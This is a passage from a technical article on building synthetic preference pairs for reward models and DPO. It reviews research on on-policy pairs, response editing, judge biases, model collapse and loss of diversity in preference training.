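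Wang and colleagues describe the original pairs as human-labelled, but they come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The general comparison is therefore between kinds of synthetic data, so it can't show that synthetic pairs match human-labelled ones.

To measure safety, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the response got a 5, the most harmful grade. These are the success rates, averaged over the six models:

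| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attacks that succeeded | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own best | Policy's own worst | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| SafeRLHF's original, chosen by people | SafeRLHF's original | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
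| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF's original, chosen by people | Policy's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. Pairs chosen this way from the policy's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. The three methods that always used the policy's own response as the rejected one did far worse than the rest, and it made little difference whether the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or SafeRLHF.

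Wang and colleagues think the chosen and rejected responses in those three sets were too easy to tell apart by style. When GPT-4o's responses were paired with the policy's own, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. A policy can lower the DPO loss on such pairs by moving towards GPT-4o's phrasing, without learning which requests to refuse. When the policy had written both responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier often confused them. Across all the data sets, safety was best when chosen and rejected responses were moderately hard to separate. When they were nearly impossible to separate, the labels probably carried too little information.

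The style explanation fits these results but remains unproven. In the set that paired people's choices with the policy's own responses, the researchers tried removing three obvious differences. Before these changes, attacks succeeded 51% of the time on the model they used. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance.

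The methods also labelled responses differently. The three worst labelled each response by its source, regardless of its content. The models already had some safety training, so their own responses to harmful requests must have included refusals. Marking all of these refusals as rejected would train a model to refuse less. This could explain much of the damage even if the responses had not differed in style.

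The fairest way to compare sources of responses is to use only the three sets that a reward model labelled. The policy's own responses still do better in that comparison, by 8 to 14 points on average, though on some models the gap is only two or three requests out of 100. The ranking also depends on the measure. *More is Less* also reports a cruder measure, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On that measure the pool of 11 models does better, with an attack success rate of 36% compared with 54% for the policy's own responses. GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable, since a model can refuse in unusual words, but the advantage of on-policy responses is less certain than the table suggests.

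The case against labelling by author is stronger. For prompts about risk, the team should have a person or model read both responses before labelling either.

### Learning from two weak responses

For general ability, labelling pairs by which model wrote each response can work surprisingly well. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it could write itself.

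In a small experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When the response with two headings was preferred, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses had three, the average hardly changed.

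DPO had taught the model to increase whatever distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, rather than to match the preferred response, and the model's outputs went far past both examples. This is useful if the distinguishing feature is accuracy, but anyone who builds pairs around a surface feature risks training a model to exaggerate it.

The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had GPT-4o score responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses. The chosen ones came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model half that size, with no judge. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, which don't include safety:

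| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the rejected responses | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| After DPO on Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

The smaller Qwen model must sometimes have written the better response. When the researchers relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o, its labels matched those based on model size 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so relabelling brought no gain on these benchmarks.

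The size of the quality gap between the two responses mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu, the model they trained, improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) with the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse than it was before training. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, and the researchers suspect that this did harm because both were much better than Tülu's own responses.

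They also prove a version of the idea for simple linear classifiers. Each classifier has a number α, which measures how closely it points in the right direction, with 1 for a perfect one. Given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, a student improves by preferring the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀E

Here α_c belongs to the better teacher, α_r to the worse one and α₀ to the student. E measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors matches the student's errors. A student with α₀ = 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with α of 0.5 and 0.3 are right about 67% and 60% of the time. With these values, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as E is below 0.09. With α₀ = 0.95, the left side would be only about 0.02.

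Unrelated errors are nearly orthogonal when there are many dimensions, so E should be close to zero. But language models trained on similar text probably share errors, and two weak teachers could then reinforce a mistake that the student already makes.

### How far apart the responses should be

A wide gap in quality between two responses also makes labels more accurate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) quantify this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that a labeller is right with probability σ(β × gap), where β is the labeller's skill, and that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. About 67.5% of labels are correct if βs is 1, and about 77.8% if it is 2. Doubling the spread in quality therefore improves accuracy as much as doubling the labeller's skill.

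However, Sun and colleagues conclude from the same analysis that the compared responses should be fairly close in reward. When one response is almost certain to win, the label gives little information about how much better it is, and the reward model's estimate of the difference becomes unstable.

As a compromise, the team can sample five responses to a planning prompt and compare the best with the worst. If those two are nearly tied, the prompt probably isn't worth using for a pair. If all five are poor, the team can add a response from another model, but should judge it the same way as the rest.

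### Breaking shortcuts by moving and editing responses

Some pairs are meant mainly to teach the reward model to ignore shortcuts such as length. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, made such pairs without writing new text, by showing the reward model a prompt with responses written for other prompts.

For the prompt about red wine on a wool rug, the method adds the two responses from each of two other prompts, say about a gym contract and a packing list. With the rug prompt's own two, that makes six responses and 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original. Eight of the other 14 pair a rug response with an added one, and the rug response is labelled the winner regardless of the other's length or formatting. In the remaining six, both responses are off topic, so the label is a tie. A long response that won under its own prompt now loses or ties under another, so length alone no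 longer predicts the label.

Most of these pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with most of the gain in Chat Hard, where it rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Learning to recognise off-topic responses doesn't help a model find a mistake in a proof, and the extra pairs may have diluted the data that did help.

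The gain also appeared when the researchers used DPO to train a policy on each reward model's labels. The policy trained on RRM's labels wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for the other policy. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only slightly, to 51.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from the pairs with a winner. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that borrowing responses from other prompts was effective.

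*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called *Crome*, which adds edited responses. A language model first lists the qualities that ought to matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The couscous example is an edit of this kind. Crome also puts pairs of responses under unrelated prompts and labels them ties, as RRM does.

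For a tie, the reward model's loss is

−½[ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 if they differ by 1 and to 1.13 if they differ by 2, whichever response has the higher score.

The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash doing the editing, and tested them on RewardBench. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that reads both responses together:

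| Subset | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The edits helped most on Safety and Reasoning, where a small change can turn a good response into a bad one. The advantage is less reliable on Chat Hard. When the Gemma model scored each response separately, as most reward models in RLHF do, *Crome* reached 65.8% and RRM 69.2%.

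Part of *Crome*'s gain comes from the model that does the editing. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini, *Crome* averaged 85.2%, and its lead over RRM fell by about half, from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take this result as evidence that the gain doesn't come only from the editor's knowledge, and that seems right.

An editor can also make unrequested changes. A model asked to make a plan less accurate may also make it shorter or vaguer, and training on the pair then reinforces the old shortcut. The team can use a diff tool to find and discard pairs with changes outside the intended passage.

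Editing is the obvious way to make the roughly 1,670 pairs in which the shorter response wins. A model could pad a chosen response with repetition to make the rejected one. But the experiment with headings shows that DPO may learn from such pairs that shorter is always better, so the team should mix in pairs where the longer response wins because it contains something the user needs.

### Making pairs without writing text

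*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, a method that works directly on the embedding of each prompt and response instead of generating text.

LENS trains a variational autoencoder, a small neural network, to compress each embedding to as few as 16 numbers and expand it again. The training also pushes chosen and rejected responses apart in the compressed form. LENS then adds a little random noise to the compressed numbers and expands the result into a new embedding, which keeps the label of the response it came from. Pairing real and synthetic chosen embeddings with real and synthetic rejected ones gives many more training pairs for a small reward model that takes embeddings as input.

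Tao and colleagues started from 1,000 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot dialogues, and another 1,000 from TL;DR, a set of summaries. They compared LENS with ordinary synthesis, in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them. To test each trained reward model, they had it pick the best of 16 responses, then scored the pick with a separate, stronger reward model:

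| Training data and reward model | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, small reward model on embeddings | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| 8 times the data, written responses, same reward model | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| 8 times the data, written responses, full language model | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| 8 times the data, LENS, small reward model on embeddings | 2.20 | 1.48 |

Generating the data took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. The generator has half a million parameters instead of 8 billion, though the 8-billion-parameter model still has to produce the embeddings first. The learned compression was essential. Adding noise directly to the embeddings gave a score of 1.46 on HH-RLHF, almost no improvement, and drawing new embeddings from a simple normal distribution lowered the score to 0.94.

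The amount of noise has to be chosen carefully, because the proof that synthetic pairs keep their labels holds only if the gap in reward between the original responses is larger than the errors that noise and compression introduce. As with paraphrases, a wrong label on an original pair is copied to the synthetic pairs made from it.

LENS is attractive for a team with few labels and little computing power, but people can't check the embeddings it produces by reading them. It also can't produce training data for DPO, which needs text. Its output stays close to responses that the team already has, so it wouldn't supply the missing planning prompts. No people judged the results, and a reward model's score is weak evidence that another reward model has improved.

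### One call to a judge

Something has to compare the two responses unless an edit or a borrowed response already determines the label. For example, an invented prompt might say, "Plan a day in York with my dad, who uses a wheelchair. We need to be back at the station by six." Plan A is short, with three step-free stops and a return at half past five. Plan B is longer and gives times for every stop, but it includes a walk on the medieval walls, which are reached by steps.

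The judge gets the prompt, both plans and an instruction such as this:

> Compare two responses to a user's request. For each one, check whether it meets every limit the user set, whether anything in it is wrong or impossible, and whether the user could act on it. Quote the words that decide each point. Do not reward length or formatting for their own sake. Then score each response from 1 to 10.

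The points are listed because a judge asked only "Which is better?" has to choose its own standard, which may change from one pair to the next. The reasons come before the scores because a language model writes in order, so reasons written afterwards can't affect the scores. The quotations make it easier for a person to check the reasoning.

The team then makes the same call with the plans in the opposite order. Suppose the judge overlooks the steps both times and gives these scores:

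| Order | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 7 | A |
| B first | 6 | 8 | B |
| Average | 7 | 7.5 | B, narrowly |

Each plan wins when it comes first, so a single call would have recorded a clear win for whichever plan came first in it. Plan A loses 2 points by moving to second position and Plan B loses 1, so coming first is worth an average of 1.5 points, three times Plan B's lead in average score. The team should treat the pair as undecided and either drop it or send it to a person.

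Repeating the call in one order wouldn't have revealed the problem. If scores vary randomly by about 1 point, averaging four calls cuts the variation to about half a point, but all four would still be biased towards the plan that came first. Swapping the order cancels this bias, provided that it is the same size both ways.

Dropping undecided pairs also has a drawback, because the remaining pairs are easier on average and give the reward model less practice with close decisions. A reward model can train on ties with the loss that *Crome* uses, but a changed verdict doesn't prove a tie. In this example, the judge missed that one plan is plainly unusable.

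### From principles to rubrics

Labelling by a judge became established with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic gave the judge a conversation, two responses and a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. These labels covered harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. The method used the judge's probability for each response as the label instead of a win or loss. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%.

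A year later, UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as a judge for general chat. GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. Tülu 3's developers followed a similar procedure with GPT-4o. They spent $10,000 on 271,000 prompts, or less than 4 cents each. At that rate, the hypothetical team's 970 prompts would cost about $36.

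Both methods apply the same few standards to every prompt. A rubric contains criteria for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write such rubrics for questions in medicine and science, then used a judge's scores against them as the reward in reinforcement learning. One way to combine the criteria is

reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and cᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

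A rubric for the York prompt might give 5 points for step-free access at every stop, 3 for being back by six, 1 for suggesting lunch and 1 for giving times. Suppose Plan A meets every criterion except giving times, so it scores 9 out of 10, or 0.9. Plan B meets every criterion except step-free access, so it scores 0.5. The rubric makes the judge check each stop for steps, so it is much less likely to miss the walls. The judge can also score each plan separately, so the order of the plans can't affect the scores.

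With a rubric, the hard part is choosing the criteria. If nobody lists step-free access, Plan B wins with full marks. A policy can also learn to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect everything else. A person can read a rubric faster than they can compare two long plans, so having people read the rubrics for a few hundred prompts may be a good use of their limited time. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations.

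### Measuring the judge's biases

The best-known measurements of judges' biases were made on models that are now obsolete. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, swapped the order of pairs of similar responses and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2024) repeated the test with 15 judges and over 150,000 comparisons. This position bias varied widely between judges and tasks, and was worst when the responses were close in quality. Because of this variation, a team can't rely on published figures for its own judge and prompts, but it can measure the bias in an afternoon.

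Length can distort results just as much. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) compared a GPT-4 model's normal responses with those it gave when asked to be concise or wordy. The concise responses had a win rate of 22.9% and the wordy ones 64.3%. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Some of the original difference may have been deserved, since a wordy response can contain more useful detail.

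The RRM results show that such a bias can hide a large improvement. Before the adjustment, the policy trained on RRM's labels won 43.3% of comparisons with GPT-4, and the policy trained on ordinary labels won 41.1%. The adjustment widened the gap from about 2 points to 19. A team using the unadjusted figures might have concluded that RRM was barely worth using.

Judges may also favour their own style. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and an early Claude model about 25 points higher, but they had too little data to be sure of a bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it, which may explain the preference. A judge from another company could therefore also favour a model's responses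 if the two models had learned similar phrasing.

The team can test for all three with a few hundred calls:

| Bias | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Judge 200 pairs in both orders and count the changed verdicts | Use both orders for every pair, and drop or relabel the pairs whose verdict changes |
| Length | Pad 100 sound responses with repetition and count how often the padded version wins | Compare responses of similar length, or adjust the scores for length |
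| Own style | Have judges from two model families label the same 200 pairs, and compare how often each picks its own family's responses | Use a judge from a family that wrote neither response, or combine judges from several families |

If 40 of the 200 verdicts change with the order, the rate is 20%, give or take 6 percentage points. At that rate the team would lose about 194 of its 970 planning pairs and keep 776, fewer than the 910 it needs. Sampling two new responses to each of the 194 prompts and judging those in both orders should recover about 155 pairs, for a total of 931.

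## What can go wrong when models train on model output

The hypothetical team now has about 931 planning pairs in which models wrote the prompts, responses and labels. It could train the policy on these pairs, sample new responses from it, have the judge label them, and train again. Each round would then learn from text that the previous round shaped, so an early flaw could grow.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

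The simplest version of this loop uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. We start with 100 real measurements and fit a curve to them by calculating their mean and variance. We then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and fit a new curve to the new numbers. Each refit is one generation.

The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It comes out slightly low, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples,

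expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

If n is 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. About 61% remains after 50 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

The fitted mean also drifts as the curve narrows. Each generation's estimate of the mean is off by a small random amount, and the next generation starts from that estimate. In expectation, the squared error of the mean equals the variance lost, so after 50 generations it is about 39% of the original variance.

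Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating variance removes the shrinkage on average, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the fitted variance in an individual run still falls to zero with probability 1. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 60% of its original variance after 50 generations, while a few runs whose variance has grown keep the average at 100%.

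### The original claim

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known warning about training models on model output. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases, or tails, of the original data. By late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

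Rare cases, such as questions about tenancy deposits, disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. If the next model learns only from that sample, it cannot recover them. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error: models too simple to represent the data, and training procedures that fit the data imperfectly.

One experiment began by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a 64-token continuation for each 64-token block in the training set, and the next generation of the model trained on that output. Performance got worse when later generations trained without any original data, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

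The test was harsher than most training pipelines because nobody filtered the output and the model generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, which makes text less varied even before any retraining.

It is also debatable whether the models collapsed. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They point out that in an earlier version of the OPT experiment, the error on real text rose at first, then fell and settled about 12.5–50% above the first model's. This result counts as collapse if the definition includes producing text unlike anything in the original data, but not if it requires error to grow without limit.

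The bell curve example causes similar confusion. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, when the variance is estimated with the n − 1 formula, the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit while the fitted curve's variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this unlimited growth comes entirely from the drifting mean, and the shrinking variance adds only a bounded amount.

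### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned the assumption that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where every model trains on the original data plus everything generated since.

In their mathematical example, each model is a linear regression. The error of the first model, which sees only real data, is

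c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d the number of input features and T the number of examples in each batch. If new data replace the old, every generation adds another c, and the nth model has an error of nc. If data accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds c/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

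The researchers also considered training on purely synthetic data from the latest model while enlarging the set each time. There the ith term is c/i, and the sum keeps growing, though slowly. These are the errors as multiples of c:

| Models trained so far | Replace | Replace, with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.50 | 1.63 |

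Keeping the earlier data therefore helps more than the extra volume alone would. After three models, the first and last columns already differ by more than a factor of two.

Language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Test error rose from generation to generation when model output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the effect of keeping the starting data, not specifically human-written data. Adding data worked less well with one type of image model. Its error on pictures of faces still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

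Accumulating synthetic data keeps the error bounded, but in the linear example the error can still be up to 64% higher than it would be with the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise argues that accumulation lets in too much synthetic data and produces a worse final model than real data would.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) tests accumulation on the bell curve. The method starts with real samples, adds a new batch each round, and fits the curve to all the samples so far without distinguishing real from generated ones. Even if every later batch is synthetic, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, at least 98% of the variance remains, compared with 61% after 50 generations of replacement.

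If each batch also contains some fresh real data, the curve can recover completely. The condition is that each round's fresh real data, measured as a share of the whole pool and summed over all rounds, grows without limit. With batches of equal size, any fixed percentage of real samples is enough, and the percentage may even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly. In simulations, the error kept falling when the real share fell as 1/ln(t + 2), where t is the round, but levelled off above zero when the share fell as 1/√t.

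Recovery can take impractically long when most of each batch is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with real data. Halving that error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. An experiment with an image generator mostly agreed with the theory, except that the images stopped improving after a while when the synthetic share was large.

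In its literature review, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a harsher result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result and Turgeman and Tirer's can both hold, because the synthetic data in their loop improve as the model does. A fixed source of flawed data repeats the same errors no matter how much of the mixture a team collects. The invented team's judge is closer to a fixed source, because it doesn't improve when the policy does.

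### What selection can restore

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied whether a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that decides which outputs to keep, can prevent the damage. Their theory covers problems with two possible labels. Let p be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct one, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after selection as long as p is below

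p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Given unlimited data, the theorem predicts perfect accuracy when the share of wrong labels before selection is below a threshold, p*, and zero accuracy when it is above. With limited data the change is less abrupt. With no selection, p* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises p* to 0.75. For example, if 60 of every 100 labels are wrong, this verifier keeps 36 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, so most of the labels it keeps are correct.

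The first test of this used a task with exact answers. A small model learned from 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the truth only 20.2% of the time, but at least one of its top 50 candidates was that close 60.4% of the time. The model couldn't pick out the accurate candidate itself. When it chose the one it rated most probable, it was within 1% only 19.2% of the time.

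A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered predictions did worse than the model that had made them. Filtering the predictions with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Even with a verifier that let through about half of the wrong predictions, the new model beat the original. In theory, p* would have to exceed the original model's error rate of about 80% for this to happen, but the new model began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65.

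News summaries were a harder test because they have no single right answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, and a model trained on these outscored one trained on the full human set. This selection used every human summary, though, so the result shows what good selection can achieve but not how to do it without a full set of human summaries.

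Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose among Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2's own choices worked better. Each model chose the summaries that were most predictable to it, so the experiment didn't test a judge that compares two responses using a list of criteria. It does show that how well a model writes is a poor guide to how well it selects. The team can estimate φ and ψ for its own judge by having people check a few hundred of the pairs the judge accepts and rejects.

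In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved for linear regression that repeatedly retraining a model on synthetic data filtered by a verifier can help at first but eventually pulls the model towards the verifier's own assumptions. When they retrained an image model on its own handwritten digits for 40 rounds, the digits stayed clear with filtering but degraded badly without it.

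If the judge in the York example keeps overlooking the steps up to the medieval walls, a policy trained on its labels for long enough will recommend the walls to wheelchair users more and more often, and the judge will score each round as an improvement.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) repeatedly trained a model on its own maths solutions, filtered by a reward model. Performance improved and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. When the amount grew from round to round, performance mostly kept rising, though some runs still declined after very long fine-tuning.

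### Which of these conditions hold in RLHF

The most alarming results come from setups where each generation discards the real data and trains on everything the previous one produced. A team doing RLHF usually keeps its human-labelled pairs, filters new responses, and runs only a few rounds. ALMA, for example, both accumulated data and selected from it over its ten rounds.

With 10,000 samples per generation, random sampling error reduces the bell curve's variance by only 0.1% over ten generations, even if no real data are kept.

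Selection can narrow the data much faster than sampling error does. Discarding the 10% of samples furthest from the mean before each refit leaves 62% of the variance after one round, about the same as after 50 rounds of sampling error with 100 samples, and 24% after three. A judge that consistently marks down unusual responses would have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues' theory treats labels only as right or wrong, so it can't represent the loss of good but unusual responses.

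Human data also need enough weight. If the team adds 36,500 paraphrases and 931 synthetic pairs to its 10,000 original pairs, only 21% of the set will have labels that people gave to those exact prompts. Most of the other pairs inherit human labels, so the set is far less synthetic than one might infer from the 21% figure. Because the team records where each label came from, it can also give human pairs more weight, an option that Turgeman and Tirer deliberately ruled out.

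Lambert's assessment fits this evidence. He associates collapse mainly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and says that using human data and several teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strongly largely avoid it. But there is little direct evidence about preference pairs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering, as in RLHF, to future work. The later tests used bell curves, regressions, images and maths problems.

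### Variety lost in preference training itself

A policy can lose variety in one round of training, even when all the labels come from humans. This loss has a different cause from model collapse, and keeping the original data doesn't prevent it.

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a known best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

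where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user asks for a metaphor about time. The starting model compares time to a river in 40% of its responses and to various other things in the rest. The reward model gives rivers a score 0.2 higher than everything else, and β is 0.05. The odds of a river then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and rivers make up 97% of the new policy's responses. People's slight preference has become a near-certainty. No synthetic label was involved.

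*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) found that in summarization experiments, RLHF made responses to the same prompt much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, although the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined a related loss in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tracked its entropy, which was closely related to how varied its responses were. Entropy fell sharply during ordinary training, mostly because training raises the probability of tokens in responses that score above their group's average.

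The loss of variety was partly avoidable. When the researchers added a term that acted whenever entropy fell below its starting level, accuracy on a set of competition problems ended up higher than without it, so preserving variety doesn't always reduce accuracy. Raising the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability also prevented the drop in entropy.

Models lost more entropy when trained on less varied data, but their accuracy hardly changed. A model trained on about 600 problems was about as accurate as one trained on 17,000, so a team that measured only accuracy would have seen little benefit from the additional problems. These experiments used problems with checkable answers, and the effects may differ in size in preference training.

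### Similar answers from different models

Using several models to write responses should restore some variety, unless the models all write similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 real user requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for stories, names or ideas. They had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 sampled requests, using settings that allow plenty of randomness, then compared the responses by embedding similarity.

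A single model's responses to the same prompt were often very similar. In roughly four out of five cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses was above 0.8. If every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.8, the 50 responses would have a Vendi score of only 3.5.

Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between pairs of models. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 responses compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver.

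Some similarity is inevitable, since any two metaphors about time share a topic, which raises the similarity of their embeddings. The study also can't show why the models' responses are similar. The models may have trained on the same web pages, on each other's output or on similar preference data. Whatever the cause, a team that samples from five models shouldn't assume it is getting five independent sets of ideas. It should compare the models' responses first, and ask people to write some if the models keep producing the same few ideas.

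### When the judge is related to the generator

Judges may favour their own responses, but they can also favour those of a different model that has learned from them. Li, Sun and colleagues named this *Preference Leakage* in a 2025 paper. They consider a judge and a generator related if the two are the same model, one was trained on the other's output, or both belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained a separate student on each set of responses, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. They measured how far a student's win rate rose when its own teacher judged it. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge averages 50%, so its teacher's result is 20% above the average.

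For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, this excess averaged about 24%. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so being related doesn't always produce a measurable bias. The judges were also poor at recognising their own students' responses. Hiding which model wrote a response therefore doesn't prevent the bias, because the judge seems to react to style or content that it doesn't identify as its own.

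The training method also mattered. The excess was about 24% after supervised fine-tuning but only about 5% after DPO. This is reassuring for preference training, although the experiment covered only small student models and a few judges.

The main danger for the hypothetical team is a false test result. If GPT-4o writes the training responses and also compares the new policy with the old one, part of any measured improvement may reflect the new policy's resemblance to GPT-4o. Leakage can also affect the labels if the judge is related to the model that wrote one response but not to the model that wrote the other. Using an unrelated judge helps with both problems, but developers don't always disclose which models' output they trained on, so the team may not know that two models are related.

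### Traits that pass through unrelated data

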